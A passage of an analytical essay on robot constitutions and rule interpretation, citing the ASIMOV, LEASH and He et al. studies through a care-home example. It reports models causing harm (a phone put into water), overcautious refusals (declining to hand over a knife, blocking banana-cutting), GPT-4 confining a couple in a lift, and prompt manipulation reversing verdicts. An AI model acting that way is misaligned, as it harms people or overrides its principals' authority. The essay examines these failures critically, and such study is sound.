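| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
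| 32 rules from science fiction, two rounds | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from photographs, ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3 per cent is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the constitution with the best average score adds only about four points to the model's score without any rules. That comparison is a little unfair, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question. The three-word rule "do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal mode. On the injury questions alone, a set of six rules helped more, raising the score from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent and roughly halving the errors.

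Most of the moral competence therefore comes from the model's training, not from the document. A short rule is enough because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has absorbed much more of what Capurro calls pre-understanding than a decision tree can hold. However, the people who write the home's rules did not choose this pre-understanding and can't inspect it.

### Noticing that a rule applies

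ASIMOV tests how a model evaluates an instruction when prompted, but a robot at work has to notice danger without being prompted, which is closer to what Kant meant by judgement.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six recent models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm. Without a written safety policy, the models caused harm in 9 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and setting. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water when told to put the item on the left into the water on the right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Some of the harm was only clumsiness. Grok 4.7, which had the worst record, also hit the table and its own camera.

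Zhu and colleagues then gave the models a written policy and added three checks. A separate, faster model reviews safety before the robot starts the task, before each action, and just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. It gives a safety score, and the robot may proceed only if the score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose, as with the ladybirds.

In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11 per cent to zero, and it safely completed slightly more tasks. On the real arm, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 tasks. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that harms something in one task out of five would still cause no harm in 13 tasks about one time in 18. Zhu and colleagues were also testing their own system. They introduced the policy and the checks together, so we can't tell how much the written rules contributed.

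The models also erred by being too cautious. One task was to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and another was to hand someone a small knife. None of the four better models completed either task safely on the real robot arm, with or without the added checks. Some never started, and others took the knife far away from the person. Refusing to hand someone a small knife is safe, but it misses the purpose of a rule about knives.

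Google DeepMind's own reports are more favourable. On 30 July 2026, it released a family of robot models and a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures, among other things, whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The model must also trigger a protective stop if the hardware fails or someone comes too close, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model in this family stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear.

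Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A nursing home could perhaps use it to sort linen, but not to lift a resident. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind's account of an earlier version, describes stopping for people as ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety system. Older models also had trouble with written limits. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports on an updated ASIMOV test in which models had to combine a robot's physical limits with visual input. Every leading model of 2025 broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints.

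In practice, it matters less than it seems whether these models only imitate the way people label dangerous situations, as a sceptic might say. If a robot keeps phones out of water in situations nobody trained it on, the phone's owner has little reason to care how it does so. The objection is stronger when a model fails in a way that a person with the same knowledge would not. Opus 5.5 can presumably explain what water does to a phone, but a new carer given that order would probably have asked whether the speaker had noticed that the item was a phone.

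### When models read the same rule differently

Unlike LADYBIRD, a robot with a constitution still has the original wording of its rules. In a live test by Sermanet and colleagues, a model with a generated constitution correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, it blocked someone from cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A banana is fairly fragile, but the model did not account for the fact that such a rule is meant for things people want to keep whole.

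*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the language model GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Asimov's Three Laws. After a passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them longer might do more harm than good. Asimov's laws forbid harming people but do not specify whether locking them in a lift counts as harm.

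To find out how often models disagree, He and colleagues took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's model Claude and asked five other models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two very general rules, one about universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

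These figures make the disagreement look deeper than it may be, because one dissenter is enough. If each of the five models independently gave an odd answer one time in eight, they would still fail to agree in about half of all cases. He and colleagues therefore also use entropy, which takes the size of the split into account:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if all five agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

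They then told all five models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from those that judges use. One is to stick closely to the wording, and another is to read a rule broadly in light of its purpose. For the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy was at or near its highest without these instructions, though how much each strategy helped depended on the rule. Without instructions, all five models tended towards the broad reading.

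This bears on the dispute between Hart and Fuller about the truck in the park. The park authority no longer has to design two different robots, because it can change some of a robot's decisions by adding a sentence that tells it to follow the rule's wording or its purpose. A nursing home could also leave its robot's constitution unchanged, replace the model, and find that the robot now treats a grandson on a screen as a visitor.

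He et al. studied chatbots, not robots, and used fairly small models that newer ones now outperform. Stronger models may agree more often, but they would still need some way to settle what a rule's writers left open.

One remedy is to write down the purposes of the rules as well as the rules themselves, and leave more to the model's judgement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. A home that did the same might avoid the mistake with the banana, but its staff would find it harder to predict what the robot would do at a bedroom door.

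A language model probably favours the reading of a rule that is most common in its training texts. Where people share a way of following the rule, this imitation is a weak objection to the model, because the common reading is usually right and a new nurse also learns it by imitation. But where the rule has an open texture, there is no common reading to imitate. The model still produces an answer, which may be worded just as confidently as its answer in a clear case.

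### Amending a rule

Sermanet and colleagues also had models revise the rules. A model takes a rule, invents a situation in which following it would be wrong, amends the rule to cover that situation, and repeats until it finds no more counterexamples. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon might refuse to make a cut that would save a patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

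Philosophers test principles in much the same way, and this is the closest these experiments come to ethical reflection. It also goes beyond the Andersons' program, which could only fit a principle to verdicts that ethicists had already agreed on. One set of 32 rules rose from an average of 68.7 per cent to 80.6 per cent after five rounds, but the Three Laws fell from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent after ten. Each amendment may have been an improvement by the model's own assessment, but the researchers needed people's labels to discover that together the amendments had made the laws worse.

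The method also starts from a rule and repairs it, so it will not lead to the conclusion that the home should drop the rule or that a robot should not be washing people. One could ask a model about either possibility directly and get a long answer.

He and colleagues propose a different kind of revision, in which a model rewrites a rule so that interpreters disagree less about it. For a set of rules C, the program looks for the version that minimises

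max D(C, s) + λΩ(C),

where the maximum is over all situations s, and Ω is a penalty for faults such as excessive length, with a weight λ. They found that rewriting made verdicts significantly more consistent. But "never open a bedroom door" would score very well on this measure, since everyone understands it, and it would be a terrible rule for a robot on night rounds. The procedure clarifies what a rule means and leaves aside whether the rule is any good.

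It can be hard to tell from a model's answer whether it has criticised a custom or followed a rule literally. In another live test, the model objected to cutting an egg because its constitution protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues do not count this as an error, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food. A vegan might reach the same verdict after years of thought, but the model seems to have reached it by applying a rule literally, as it did with the fragile banana.

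The adversary test gives the sceptic better evidence. Adding a few sentences to the prompt cut the agreement of the model without a constitution from 83.6 to 33.6 per cent, which suggests that the model has no convictions of its own. One can reply that an actor also voices a villain's opinions, and that the model gives its usual verdicts without those sentences. The test shows that whoever writes the prompt can reverse many of the model's verdicts, though it does not prove that the usual ones reflect no convictions. This is a good reason not to let a robot's criticisms change its rules automatically.

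### Proposing a rule and adopting it

Suppose the care robot has a rule to knock and wait ten seconds before entering, and one resident is deaf. After a week of startling her, the robot suggests flashing the light in her room instead. This may well be a better rule than the one the staff wrote, but that doesn't give the robot permission to start using it, just as a good idea doesn't entitle a visiting professor of nursing to rewrite the home's rules. The resident might hate flashing lights, and the home is accountable to her and her family for what happens in her room.

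Sermanet and colleagues accept this distinction. "Humans have the final say", they write, and they want people to review a constitution before a robot uses it. Under one generated rule, the robot had to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision". They suggest that a healthcare establishment might want a supervisor present at all times, while another owner would delete the rule. Human review is needed because the model lacks information about the robot's setting unless someone provides it.

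The constitution with the best average score has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. No meeting of nurses and residents will read all of that carefully, and if they approve it unread, they have in effect left the choice of rules to the model. The set of 32 rules from science fiction is about one twenty-fourth as long and scores only two points lower, so a care home that takes its authority over the rules seriously should choose the shorter set.

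A robot can also make rules without proposing them, through how it interprets existing ones. When it first decides that a face on a screen counts as a visitor, it settles a question the staff left open, and it may decide later cases the same way. When judges interpret a law, they publish their reasons and their rulings can be appealed. He and colleagues observe that the usual methods of training models on written principles have no comparable safeguard. A home could require the robot to record such decisions and report new ones to the morning shift. It would be better for the robot to ask beforehand, which is one reason ASIMOV-Agentic's test of whether models ask for help is useful. But staff would soon switch off a robot that woke the night nurse over every doubtful word.

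The system that Zhu and colleagues built separates ability from permission. The model that plans the robot's movements may propose anything, but it needs a new permit for each task and each action. People write the policy and can adapt it to the place where the robot works. Another model issues the permits, so a machine decides many times an hour what that policy allows.

### Robots as ethicists

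Capurro told Weng in 2017 that the idea of robots becoming "philosophers or ethicists" belonged to science fiction. One argument that this is out of date is that language models can now do some of an ethicist's ordinary work, which includes reading a hospital's rules, thinking of patients for whom they would go wrong, and suggesting changes for other people to accept or reject. Engineers also connect models of the same kind to robot arms. An ethics committee would be foolish to ignore a good counterexample just because a model produced it. If Capurro was predicting that machines would not produce useful criticism of moral rules, he was proved wrong in less than ten years.

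The argument that Capurro's view still holds depends on his definition of an ethicist as someone able to reflect critically on who she is. None of these tests measures that ability. ASIMOV has questions about chainsaws and wet floors, and RoboRisk, the set of tasks that Zhu and colleagues used, covers knives and spilled drinks. A robot is also outside the society whose customs are in question, and Capurro told Weng that it makes no sense to hold machines morally responsible. A robot that argues for more privacy has none of its own to lose, and it does not have to answer to the resident if its advice is bad.

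As with the oxymoron argument, no experiment could count against the part of this defence about belonging to a society. Experiments can test what machines are able to do, but so far they have mostly tested whether models can recognise danger and follow or repair a rule when told to. It would be more telling if a robot, during its ordinary rounds and without a prompt asking for criticism, objected to walking in on residents with dementia and kept to its objection when a nurse rephrased the order.
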